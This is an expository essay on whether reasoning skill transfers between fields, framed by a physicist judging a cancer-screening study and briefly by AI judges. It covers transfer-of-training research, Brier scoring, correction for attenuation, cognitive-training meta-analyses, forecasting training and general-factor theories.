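# Does reasoning skill transfer from one field to another? Evidence on human experts and AI judges

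## What it means for reasoning skill to transfer

Reasoning skill transfers when an ability to weigh evidence, learned in one field, carries over to another. Schools depend on this because pupils have to use what they learn in class elsewhere, and psychologists have studied it for more than a century. It also matters to anyone deciding whose judgement to rely on. The same question of whether skill carries over now arises with AI judges, which are AI models used to score or compare answers, arguments and other work. For example, a developer may have checked such a model on mathematics and want its verdicts on law.

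Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to offer everyone over fifty a scan for a certain cancer. In the only available study, patients whose cancer the scan found lived an average of six years after diagnosis, while patients who came in with symptoms lived an average of three. A respected physicist looks at these figures and declares that the scan saves lives.

A case like this raises three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether training in physics improved the physicist's medical reasoning. The second is whether good physicists tend to be good at medical reasoning, whatever the cause. The third is whether the physicist's record in physics gives the hospital reason to trust the verdict.

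### How the answers can differ

Suppose physics departments admit only people who are already quick, careful and good with numbers, and those qualities also help with medical evidence. Good physicists will then tend to be good at judging medical evidence too, even if their physics training did nothing to improve that skill. A department could test this by admitting students by lottery from a pool of equally strong applicants. If the training didn't help, the applicants who lost the lottery would judge medical studies just as well, years later, as those who won.

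Training in one field can also improve reasoning in another without making people's scores in the two fields correlate. Suppose a compulsory course on measurement error raises every physics student's score on a test of medical reasoning by five points out of a hundred. The training has improved their medical reasoning, but because everyone gained the same five points, their ranking on the medical test hasn't changed. If that ranking was unrelated to their ranking in physics before the course, it remains unrelated afterward.

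Transfer alone isn't enough to justify trusting someone's judgement outside their field. Good physicists might read medical studies better than mediocre physicists do and still get most of them wrong, in which case the hospital should ignore them all. Or they might get most of them right while the hospital's oncologist gets nearly all of them right. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, a philosophical paper on experts who pass judgement outside their field, Ballantyne (2018) counts people as experts only if they have enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A physicist reading medical studies may have much of the skill but almost none of the evidence.

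But trust can also be reasonable when the two skills have no general connection. If the hospital wants to know what dose of radiation reaches a tumour behind a bone, much of the question is physics. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" because answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. A physicist's good record in physics is a reason to trust them on the physical part of the answer, but someone else has to supply the rest.

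### Domains and the distance between them

A domain, such as geology or contract law, is a body of questions that share subject matter, methods and standards of evidence. Domains can overlap. Ballantyne points out that biochemists and molecular biologists work on some of the same questions with different resources. The philosopher Ennis, writing in 1989 on whether critical thinking is specific to a subject, complained that "domain", "field" and "subject" are all too vague for the theories that depend on them. Because of this vagueness, people can draw different conclusions about transfer from the same facts. Someone who treats cardiology and oncology as separate domains will find more skill transferring between domains than someone who treats medicine as a single domain.

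Transfer of training is improvement on one task caused by practice or teaching on another. Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the trained one and far when it does not. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) give the example of near transfer in a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car built much like earlier models, and of far transfer in a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment. Training can also worsen performance on another task, which Perkins and Salomon call negative transfer. They note that people learning a second language often use the word order of their first, but usually correct this with experience.

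Near and far are rough terms, and Perkins and Salomon warn that they don't rest on a strict measure of closeness. They mention a well-known puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes between pegs. Psychologists have rewritten it as a logically equivalent story about three monsters passing crystal globes to one another. Perkins and Salomon leave open whether the step from rings to monsters is near, because the structure is the same, or far, because nothing on the surface is. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of such research, distinguishes nine dimensions along which a trained task and a new one can differ, and concludes that giving a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. For example, a statistical table in a physics journal may be quite close to one in a medical journal, even though physics and medicine are far apart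 in subject matter.

### What there is to carry over

The physicist was at best too quick to judge the scan. A scan finds tumours earlier, so survival after diagnosis is counted from an earlier date. Suppose a patient would die three years after symptoms led to a diagnosis. If a scan finds the tumour three years before those symptoms, and the patient dies on the same day anyway, survival after diagnosis doubles to six years. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

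The physicist could miss the flaw for several reasons. They may lack knowledge of the field, such as what lead-time bias is or how slowly this kind of tumour grows. They may lack general ability, meaning the capacity to follow a complicated argument on any subject. They may not know, or not apply, a rule of inference, in this case that durations are comparable only if they are measured from the same starting point. Or they could have found the flaw with ten minutes' thought but didn't care to make the effort, perhaps because a scan once caught a relative's tumour and they welcomed the conclusion.

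The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry makes much the same distinctions. It separates the willingness to think critically from the ability to do so, and knowledge of the principles of good thinking from knowledge of the subject matter. It adds that a thinker who knows a principle must also recognise that it applies to the case in hand before applying it. A physicist who would never compare two particle lifetimes measured from different starting points may fail to see that the survival figures contain the same mistake. Willingness can also vary by subject, and the entry gives the example of a person who is open-minded about scientific issues but not about religious ones.

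Philosophers of education disagree about how much each ingredient matters. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, McPeck takes an extreme position, holding that the major ingredient of critical thinking is "context-specific, field-dependent knowledge and information" and that general reasoning skills contribute little, if anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits this position into separate claims. The strongest is that a general thinking ability is impossible in principle, because all thinking is about something. This seems false, since people can learn to spot a confusion between necessary and sufficient conditions whatever the topic. A milder claim is that the norms of good thinking vary from field to field. This is partly true, since the principles for solving a differential equation don't help decide whether a painting is a real Picasso. But some principles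 apply across many fields, such as drawing a prediction from a hypothesis and testing it. The remaining claim is that a person who thinks well in one area will not necessarily do so in another. This claim is empirical, and only data can settle how often it is true.

Neither camp denies that subject knowledge is necessary. Someone who knows perfectly how to test hypotheses still needs some idea of which ones are plausible. So it would be surprising if all the parts of "reasoning skill" transferred together. For example, a rule about fair comparison is as useful in contract law as anywhere else, provided that somebody thinks to use it, but facts about tumours are no help there.

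### Scoring a judge who gives probabilities

To test whether reasoning skill transfers, researchers have to measure it, which they can do most cleanly when people state probabilities for events whose outcomes later become known. Good probability judgments have two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated judge gives each of many treatments a 70 percent chance of working, about 70 percent of them work. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

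The usual overall measure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the squared gap between forecast and outcome and averaging it over all forecasts. For yes-or-no events the modern form is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

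where n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Hedging does not pay, because a person who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and that is smallest when p equals q. Brier summed the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original scale ran from 0 to 2 and its figures are double the modern ones.

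Suppose two judges assess ten treatments, four of which work. The first judge knows only that about 40 percent of such treatments succeed, so she gives each a 0.4 probability of working. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.36 for each of the four successes and 0.16 for each of the six failures, so her average squared gap is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. The second judge gives a probability of 0.9 to each treatment that works and 0.6 to each that does not, so his average squared gap is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.22.

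The two judges have nearly equal scores, but their forecasts are very different. The judge who always says 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good treatment from a bad one. The other separates them without error but is far too optimistic about the failures. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a paper on evaluating classifiers, criticises machine learning researchers for relying on the total Brier score, which mixes calibration and discrimination. A long-established remedy from weather forecasting is to split the score into parts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists these as miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, where uncertainty is how unpredictable the events were. The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the judge who always says 0.4, that is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and for the optimist it is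 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.22.

Some parts of reasoning skill may transfer to a new field without the others. For example, a physicist might be good at telling strong medical studies from weak ones but have no idea how often even the strong ones fail to hold up. The physicist's rankings of the studies would be useful, but the probabilities they gave would not be, at least until someone rescaled them.

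### Why noisy tests hide real connections

The cross-domain correlation measures how closely people's standing in one domain matches their standing in another. It is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Researchers can only correlate test scores, though, and luck affects every score.

The reliability of a measure is how well its scores agree with scores from a second test of the same kind. (Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration.) The British psychologist Charles Spearman, who worked out much of this theory in 1904, treated each observed score as a true score plus an error. In this model, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If the errors on two tests are unrelated, they increase the spread of each set of scores but not how much the two sets vary together,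 so they weaken the correlation. Spearman re-examined earlier studies that had found almost no link between simple mental tests and intelligence, and attributed much of this to poor measurement (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*).

Spearman's correction, as Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, sets it out, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

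Suppose a group of physicists takes a long physics test with a reliability of 0.8 and a short medical test with a reliability of 0.5, and the scores correlate at 0.40. To correct for the tests' unreliability, we divide that correlation by the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, which is about 0.63. The corrected correlation is also about 0.63, so the link is fairly strong even though it looked modest in the raw scores.

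The correction estimates how closely the underlying skills are related, but it does not make one physicist's test result more useful to a hospital. Schumacker stresses that it does not change the measures or their predictive power. With these numbers, the physics score as measured correlates at about 0.57 with true medical skill (0.40 divided by the square root of 0.5), because luck still affects the physics score. The correction sometimes yields a value above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and is a sign that the errors were not random.

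Selection can also hide a connection. Professional physicists have all passed through the same demanding selection, so they vary less in ability than the general population, and a connection may be harder to detect among them. Spearman also discussed this effect, under the name "restriction of range."

### Rank and level

Even a perfect, noise-free correlation leaves out something the hospital needs to know. Here are invented scores for four judges, showing the percentage of yes-or-no questions each gets right in three domains. Guessing would give 50%.

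| Judge | Physics | Cancer screening | Basic anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 56 | 95 |
| B | 84 | 54 | 97 |
| C | 76 | 52 | 94 |
| D | 68 | 50 | 96 |

The correlation between the four judges' physics and cancer screening scores is exactly 1, so the best judge of physics is also the best judge of screening, but even that judge is barely better than chance at screening. The correlation between physics and anatomy scores is 0, yet all four judges are excellent at anatomy. Correlation measures the judges' relative standing and ignores their level, which is how good their judgements are in absolute terms. The hospital can therefore use the physics scores to pick the best of the four to advise on screening, but to decide whether to listen to any of them, it needs to know their level at screening, which the correlation doesn't show.

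Levels are hard to compare across domains because some domains are easier. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, separates accuracy from skill, since forecasts can be more accurate in one place merely because the weather there is easier to predict. The Brier score has the same weakness. A judge who knows only the base rate (how often such events happen) scores 0.25 where half the events happen and less than 0.05 where one in twenty does. The working group therefore measures skill as improvement over a reference forecast, often the base rate itself. By that standard, the optimist with the ten treatments, at 0.22 against 0.24, improved on the base rate by about 8 percent. Cohen's kappa similarly adjusts for how often two raters would agree by chance. But calculating any of these figures for the physicist requires medical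 questions with known answers, which can't be obtained from a record in physics.

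## Whether training in one field improves reasoning in another

### Formal discipline and shared elements

In the nineteenth century, many schools defended long hours of Latin and geometry by arguing that these subjects trained the mind itself. According to this doctrine, which educators called formal discipline, a pupil who had worked through Euclid would reason better about law or business. If it is true, a physics degree should make people better judges of cancer studies, even if the course never covers medicine.

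The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested the doctrine in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They measured how well people did one task, trained them on another until they had clearly improved, and then measured the first task again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both an e and an s, and took tests on marking words before and after. In the first paper of the series, which describes work with six people, they concluded that practice on one task improved another only where the two had identical elements. Getting better at one task could even make people worse at a similar one.

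These were small experiments on narrow skills, but Thorndike and Woodworth framed the question much more broadly, using the word "function" for the mental basis of anything from marking letters to playing chess, reasoning and morality. Their explanation, shared-elements theory, has lasted better than the experiments. According to the theory, training on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements, so near transfer should be frequent and far transfer rare. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of analytic geometry, which should help a student with calculus because the two subjects overlap, whereas Latin sentence structure should not.

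The theory doesn't specify what counts as an element. If elements are things like symbols, instruments and facts, then particle physics and cancer screening have almost none in common. But if "compare durations only when they start from the same point" is an element, the two fields share what the physicist needed to recognize that the survival figures were misleading. Much of the later disagreement about transfer is about whether people can learn elements that abstract and use them in a new field.

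### What a chess master knows

Research on chess suggests that a lot of expertise is tied to familiar situations. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who then rebuilt each one from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly when the position came from a real game, compared with about four for the beginner, but did no better than the beginner when the pieces were arranged at random.

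A generally superior memory would have helped with both kinds of board. Chase and Simon inferred that the master remembered a handful of familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, while the beginner had to remember single pieces. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, estimate that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks and argue that knowledge this specific can hardly transfer to other fields. Sala and colleagues cite studies in which experts performed noticeably worse even when they moved to a neighbouring sub-domain of their own field.

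If physicists are like chess masters in this respect, some of what looks like quick reasoning in physics is recognition of familiar problems, and that recognition won't help them in medicine. But the chess experiments measured memory for positions, so they don't rule out that masters also learn something general, such as a habit of checking the opponent's best reply before committing to a move.

### Having an idea and thinking of it

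People may be able to transfer an idea from one field to another even if they cannot transfer stored patterns. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10 percent of students found it unaided.

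Other students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to the fortress are mined to explode under a large force, so the general sends small groups down many roads to arrive at the same time. Across Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 30 percent of students who had read such a story solved the tumour problem without further help. When told that the story might be useful, about 75 percent solved it.

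Most students could apply the story's idea when prompted, but more than half of those who could didn't think of it by themselves. They understood the idea but had no sign that a story about an army was relevant to a question about a tumour. In a 1983 follow-up paper, Gick and Holyoak found that students who compared two stories with the same structure were more likely to spot the connection unprompted, presumably because the comparison drew attention to what the stories had in common.

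*When and where do we apply what we learn?*, by Barnett and Ceci, proposes nine dimensions for judging how far a skill has to transfer. Three concern the skill: whether the person learned a specific procedure or a general principle; whether the test measures speed, accuracy or a change of approach; and whether the person only has to carry out the skill or must first recall it and recognise that it applies. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time since training, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or in company, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. The fortress and tumour problems differ widely in subject, but the students attempted the second minutes after the first, in the same room and as the same kind of written exercise, so the overall distance was short. A physicist who joins a hospital committee twenty years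 after graduate school faces a longer distance on nearly every dimension, and nobody will point out that the committee's figures resemble a mistake in timing particle decays.

### Training the mind with chess, music and memory exercises

Cognitive training, a modern counterpart of formal discipline, tries to raise general mental ability by exercising it. Some programmes train working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical exercise, a person watches a stream of letters and presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Other programmes teach children chess or a musical instrument in the hope of improving their reasoning, mathematics or reading.

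Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, according to Sala and Gobet. This gap is weak evidence of transfer, because cleverer people may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing children who receive the training with children who don't. When Sala and Gobet pooled such experiments, the trained groups scored higher by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory training. A gain of 0.34 would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

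Most of this advantage disappeared in better-designed experiments, which gave the control group another engaging activity. These active controls guard against a placebo effect, in which children improve because they are excited by a new activity or expect to do well. Music training had an average effect of 0.25 against controls who did nothing special, but 0.03 against active controls. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 with either kind of control group, so it helped, but only on tasks similar to the training.

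Sala, Aksayli and colleagues then pooled the results of 14 existing meta-analyses (a second-order meta-analysis), covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants. They built three statistical models. Model 1 covers the effect of working-memory training on memory tests (near transfer). Model 2 covers its effect on far-transfer measures such as reasoning, language and processing speed. Model 3 adds the far-transfer results for chess, music, video games and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with mental tasks. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations.

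| | All studies | All studies, corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: working memory, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Model 2: working memory, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Model 3: all programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Publication bias occurs when researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. It matters most for small studies, and the typical group in these studies had only about 20 people, too few to reliably detect anything but an implausibly large effect of 0.8 or 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. If small studies are published only when they happen to find a large effect, published small studies will show larger effects than big ones. Sala and colleagues therefore correct for the bias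 mainly by plotting effects against their standard errors, fitting a line, and using it to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would be expected to find.

The correction involves some judgement. When it gave no evidence of a real effect, the researchers generally used the estimate closest to zero, which favours the null result. This makes little difference, because with active controls the correction changes the averages by at most 0.05, and the far-transfer averages were already tiny before the correction.

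A second-order analysis can also estimate how much of the difference between meta-analyses is real and how much is chance. For far transfer, Sala and colleagues attributed all of it to chance. This result bears on a joint paper in which 48 cognitive-training researchers argued against lumping types of training together because each works differently. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, reply that people easily mistake chance variation in results for real differences. They borrow an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies from a single true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to one's employer. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and readers can find patterns in this noise, for example that large organisations show the link more often than small ones.

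This is good evidence that working-memory exercises do little for general ability. The evidence is weaker for chess, where only three studies had active controls. Their average effect was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.25. Sala and colleagues also go well beyond their data when they call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". They acknowledge that, strictly, the findings apply only to the programmes and populations they examined. They also cite research in which ordinary schooling has a modest but fairly consistent effect on general cognitive ability. More importantly for the physicist, none of these programmes was designed to teach people how to weigh evidence.

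### The dispute over music

The sharpest criticism of the null result comes from *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021), which reanalyzes the data from a later Sala and Gobet meta-analysis of 54 music studies. In the original analysis, music training had an average effect of 0.18 overall but only 0.06 in studies with active controls.

Bigand and Tillmann point out that some of those active control groups had an unfair advantage. In several studies, the control children practised phonological skills, such as picking out the sounds in words, and then both groups took a test of those skills. The music group had to show far transfer to match a control group that needed only near transfer, so if the two groups tied, the music lessons may have worked rather well. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, then studies with no test before the training, and then seven outlying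 results. After these exclusions, the average effect was 0.23, and the type of control group no longer made a statistically significant difference.

They are right about the unfair comparisons. An active control should rule out the effects of excitement and expectation, and a control group that has practised for the test does more than that. But 0.23 is not a good estimate of what music does, because it mixes 17 studies that had active controls with about twice as many that did not, which are open to placebo effects. In the studies with active controls, the average was 0.13 after the first step, 0.15 after the second and 0.17 after the third. Only the last of these differs significantly from zero, and the researchers reached it by dropping three more results out of 83. The type of control made no significant difference, but with so few studies a real difference could easily go undetected.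 These estimates are also not corrected for publication bias.

The effect of music lessons on other cognitive tests is therefore probably between zero and about 0.15. Bigand and Tillmann reasonably say that even a small benefit is welcome from an activity that is cheap and that children enjoy. This disagreement hardly matters for the question of reasoning, because these studies measure outcomes like vocabulary, memory span and processing speed. A child could improve on all of them and still make the mistake of believing that the scan saves lives.

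### Teaching the rules of evidence

Other researchers have tried to teach the rules themselves. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples reflect the population they come from more closely than small ones do. Some people received an explanation of the rule, some received worked examples, and some received both. All then worked on everyday problems, such as how much to conclude from one good meal at a restaurant. Either kind of training led people to use statistical reasoning more often and better, and the combination worked best.

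The researchers also tested transfer to a much more distant setting. They telephoned students in an introductory statistics course, some at the start of term and some at the end, and presented the call as a survey about sport. One question asked why baseball players who win the award for best newcomer usually do less well the following year. A statistical answer is that an outstanding first season is partly luck, which seldom repeats. Students called at the end of term gave statistical answers more often on some of the questions. The setting was far from the classroom on several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, since the students were on the telephone, talking about sport, and had no reason to think of their course.

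The effect on other subjects fades with time. In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett trained people on examples from one subject. Immediately afterwards, these people did equally well on problems from that subject and from another. Two weeks later, they did worse on the other subject, though still better than people with no training. They may have had trouble thinking of the rule, as with the fortress story.

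In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested the reasoning of graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry, then tested them again two years later. Some questions covered statistics and research methods, applied to both scientific studies and everyday matters. Others covered conditional logic, or working out what follows from "if p, then q". On the statistical and methodological questions, the psychology students' scores rose by about 70 percent and the medical students' by about 25 percent, while the law and chemistry students did not improve. On conditional logic, the psychology, medical and law students improved, but the chemistry students did not.

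These students were not randomly assigned to their fields, so those in one field might have been about to improve anyway. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) raises this as a weakness of the statistics-course and graduate-school studies in general. But it is hard to see why growing older would improve law students' logic without improving their statistical reasoning. That pattern is what we would expect if people learn the rules their training makes them use. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with variable, uncertain causes, so they need statistical rules more than chemists, who can usually control their samples. The graduate-school study did not include physicists, but in this respect many of them work more like chemists than like psychologists.

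Other researchers have tried to train people out of particular biases. According to the research that Chang and colleagues review, telling people that a bias exists does little, and teaching them a procedure, such as considering how the opposite conclusion might be true, works better. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* describes an experiment of this kind with 43 trainees at a Canadian military school. After brief instruction in how to lay out the information, the trainees got better at revising probabilities in light of new evidence. This is close to near transfer, because the test resembled the lesson.

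In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues found that a single session with a video or an interactive game reduced several biases, both immediately and at least two months later. The game, which gave people feedback and practice, worked better than the video. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training also worked outside the laboratory in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave the game to 290 graduate business students, some before and some after the students worked on a business case for their course. The case, about whether to enter a car in a race, copied the structure of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students didn't know it was connected to the training. Those who played the game first were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior option, which looked attractive only to someone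 who sought evidence in its favour.

This result is more relevant to the hospital than most, because nobody prompted the students to use what they had learned. However, it comes from one case in one school, and the timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which students were trained first.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The largest randomised test of such training comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university teams competed to predict political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The training covered common biases and principles such as starting from a reference class, which means asking how often similar events have happened before.

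Chang and colleagues report that over four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of the control group. If an untrained forecaster had scored 0.30, a similar trained one would have scored about 0.27 or 0.28. The gain is modest but striking for an hour of training, and it held across questions as different as whether Russia would test a missile and whether a no-fly zone would come into force in Syria. However, the course also taught some political knowledge, so its content was not entirely general.

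Two later reanalyses question what the training improved. Forecasters in the tournament could choose which questions to answer and when to start, and the usual Brier score averaged a person's errors only over the days after their first forecast. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event eventually happens. One forecaster says 70 percent on the first day and never changes it. Another waits until day 95, when the outcome is nearly certain, and says 98 percent. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the first scores 0.18 and the second less than 0.001, although the first showed more foresight.

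Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose scores that take timing into account. Their preferred version treats each day without a forecast as a fifty-fifty guess and gives later days more weight. On that score, the early forecaster still gets 0.18, while the one who waited gets 0.44. When they rescored the tournament data, they found that training had a small association with better ordinary Brier scores but none with any of the scores that included timing. Because they tested 29 variables at once, they used very strict confidence intervals of 99.92 percent and could easily have missed a small benefit.

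The other reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024), used a statistical model to separate forecasters' underlying ability from their choices about which questions to answer and when. In the first two years of data, accounting for those choices greatly reduced or eliminated the benefits of training and teamwork, and in some cases reversed them. Mellers, one of the psychologists behind the original research, replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters must have. Mellers proposes a joint experiment with the critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

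Chang and colleagues compared each forecast with others on the same question, which largely removes the benefit of picking easy questions but not the benefit of waiting to forecast. But question choice and timing come after the training and may be among its effects. A forecaster who has learned to be wary of overconfidence might well wait for more evidence, and controlling for timing would then remove part of the training's effect. That part is useful to someone running a forecasting tournament, but much less useful to a hospital that needs a judgment on the evidence it has today.

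The training probably improved people's ordinary scores by changing what they did, but it is uncertain how much better they became at weighing a given body of evidence.

### How both findings can be true

Shared-elements theory is consistent with both sets of results if a rule of inference counts as an element. Practice at matching letters improves a skill that reading comprehension tests don't require. A statistics course teaches that small samples are unreliable, which helps people answer a question about a newcomer's batting average. The failures come from trying to enlarge a general capacity, while the successes come from teaching people a particular tool and testing them on problems where it works. Because a lesson on lead-time bias doesn't need to increase general ability, it could succeed even if working-memory training failed completely.

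Read this way, the theory risks explaining any result, since one can usually find a shared element after a success and deny that there was one after a failure. The graduate-school study is useful because one can predict which of the students' scores will rise from what their field makes them practise, before seeing any results.

People also have to think of the rules when they apply. Gick and Holyoak's students had a usable idea but mostly didn't think of it. A good statistics course should make a rule easier to recognise in unfamiliar material, because it gives people many varied examples and a name for what they have in common. Fong and Nisbett's results after a two-week delay suggest, though, that the benefit partly fades unless people keep using the rule. Practising a rule daily for years in one field may work better, but perhaps only for problems that look like the field's own.

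Some of the contrast may also reflect how hard researchers have looked for flaws. Cognitive training seemed promising too, until larger reviews looked separately at studies with active controls. There are fewer studies on teaching rules of evidence, and they have received much less scrutiny. The one programme with a large randomised trial is now in dispute. Some of the reported gains would probably shrink under the same scrutiny, but they are less likely to vanish, because teaching someone a new rule is much easier than expanding their working memory.

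This also limits the practical advice that the null results can support. Sala and colleagues conclude that schools and professions should teach domain-specific knowledge instead of "general and allegedly transferable skills". Their evidence is a good reason not to give children chess lessons to improve their mathematics, but it is not evidence about whether lawyers should take a course in statistics, because none of the programmes they reviewed taught statistics.

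## Whether people who reason well on one task reason well on others

People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at many others, so the best physicists may still be the best judges of medical evidence even if a physics degree doesn't improve medical reasoning. Psychologists have measured this tendency since Spearman's time, at first with intelligence tests and more recently with tests of judgement.

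### The general factor

People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even on tasks as different as defining words and completing patterns of shapes. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single general factor, g, on which everyone has some score. In the simplest version, g is all that the tests have in common, and each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, pattern completion 0.7 and digit memory 0.5, vocabulary should correlate at 0.56 with pattern completion and at 0.40 with digit memory. Researchers start from the observed correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them.

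A good fit does not show what causes the correlations. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019), the theory of general intelligence treats the statistical factor as an ability inside each person that produces their scores. But the same correlations can arise without that ability. Suppose the mind has a hundred unrelated small skills, and each test draws equally on a random fifty of them. Two tests will share about twenty-five skills and so correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis will then find a strong general factor, even though no general ability produced the scores.

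This second explanation is called sampling theory. According to process overlap theory, a related modern account, tests correlate because they use some of the same general processes alongside specialised ones. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, look for those shared processes. A third explanation is mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them measured twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A single underlying g does not predict this pattern.

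*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) notes that a century of research has produced no consensus on the origin of g, and that all three explanations may be partly right. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing an adviser, because the correlations are equally useful whatever causes them, but it matters a great deal to a teacher. If sampling theory is right, practice on one test will help with another only through the skills the two tests share, so the failure of working-memory training is compatible with a strong general factor.

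### Six tests of decision-making

People taking intelligence tests rarely have to weigh evidence or make a decision. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff designed the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery to measure how well people follow accepted principles of good decisions. In one question, a buyer has paid $100 towards a ring and owes another $100, but a shop across the street now sells the same ring for $90. The buyer should buy the $90 ring, since the first $100 is gone either way, but many people are reluctant to waste it.

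Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, gave the battery to 214 people aged 30, 146 of whom had taken a youth version at 19. The table shows each task's reliability at 30, estimated from how strongly its items correlate with each other, and the correlation between scores at 19 and 30.

| Task | What it requires | Reliability | Correlation over 11 years |
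|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Picking the product that a stated rule selects | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Recognising social norms | Estimating how many peers would excuse, say, stealing | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money already lost | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Resistance to framing | Choosing alike whether outcomes appear as gains or losses | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that obey the rules of probability | 0.65 | 0.07 |
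| Under/overconfidence | Matching confidence to the share of answers that are right | 0.80 | −0.03 |

The average correlation between tasks was only 0.15, or about 0.23 after correcting for unreliability. With a correlation of 0.15, a person in the top half on one task has about a 55 percent chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50 percent if the tasks were unrelated. *The Fatalistic Decision Maker* (2019) reports similar correlations for four of the tasks in 346 people, ranging from 0.00 between framing and sunk costs to 0.33 between decision rules and social norms.

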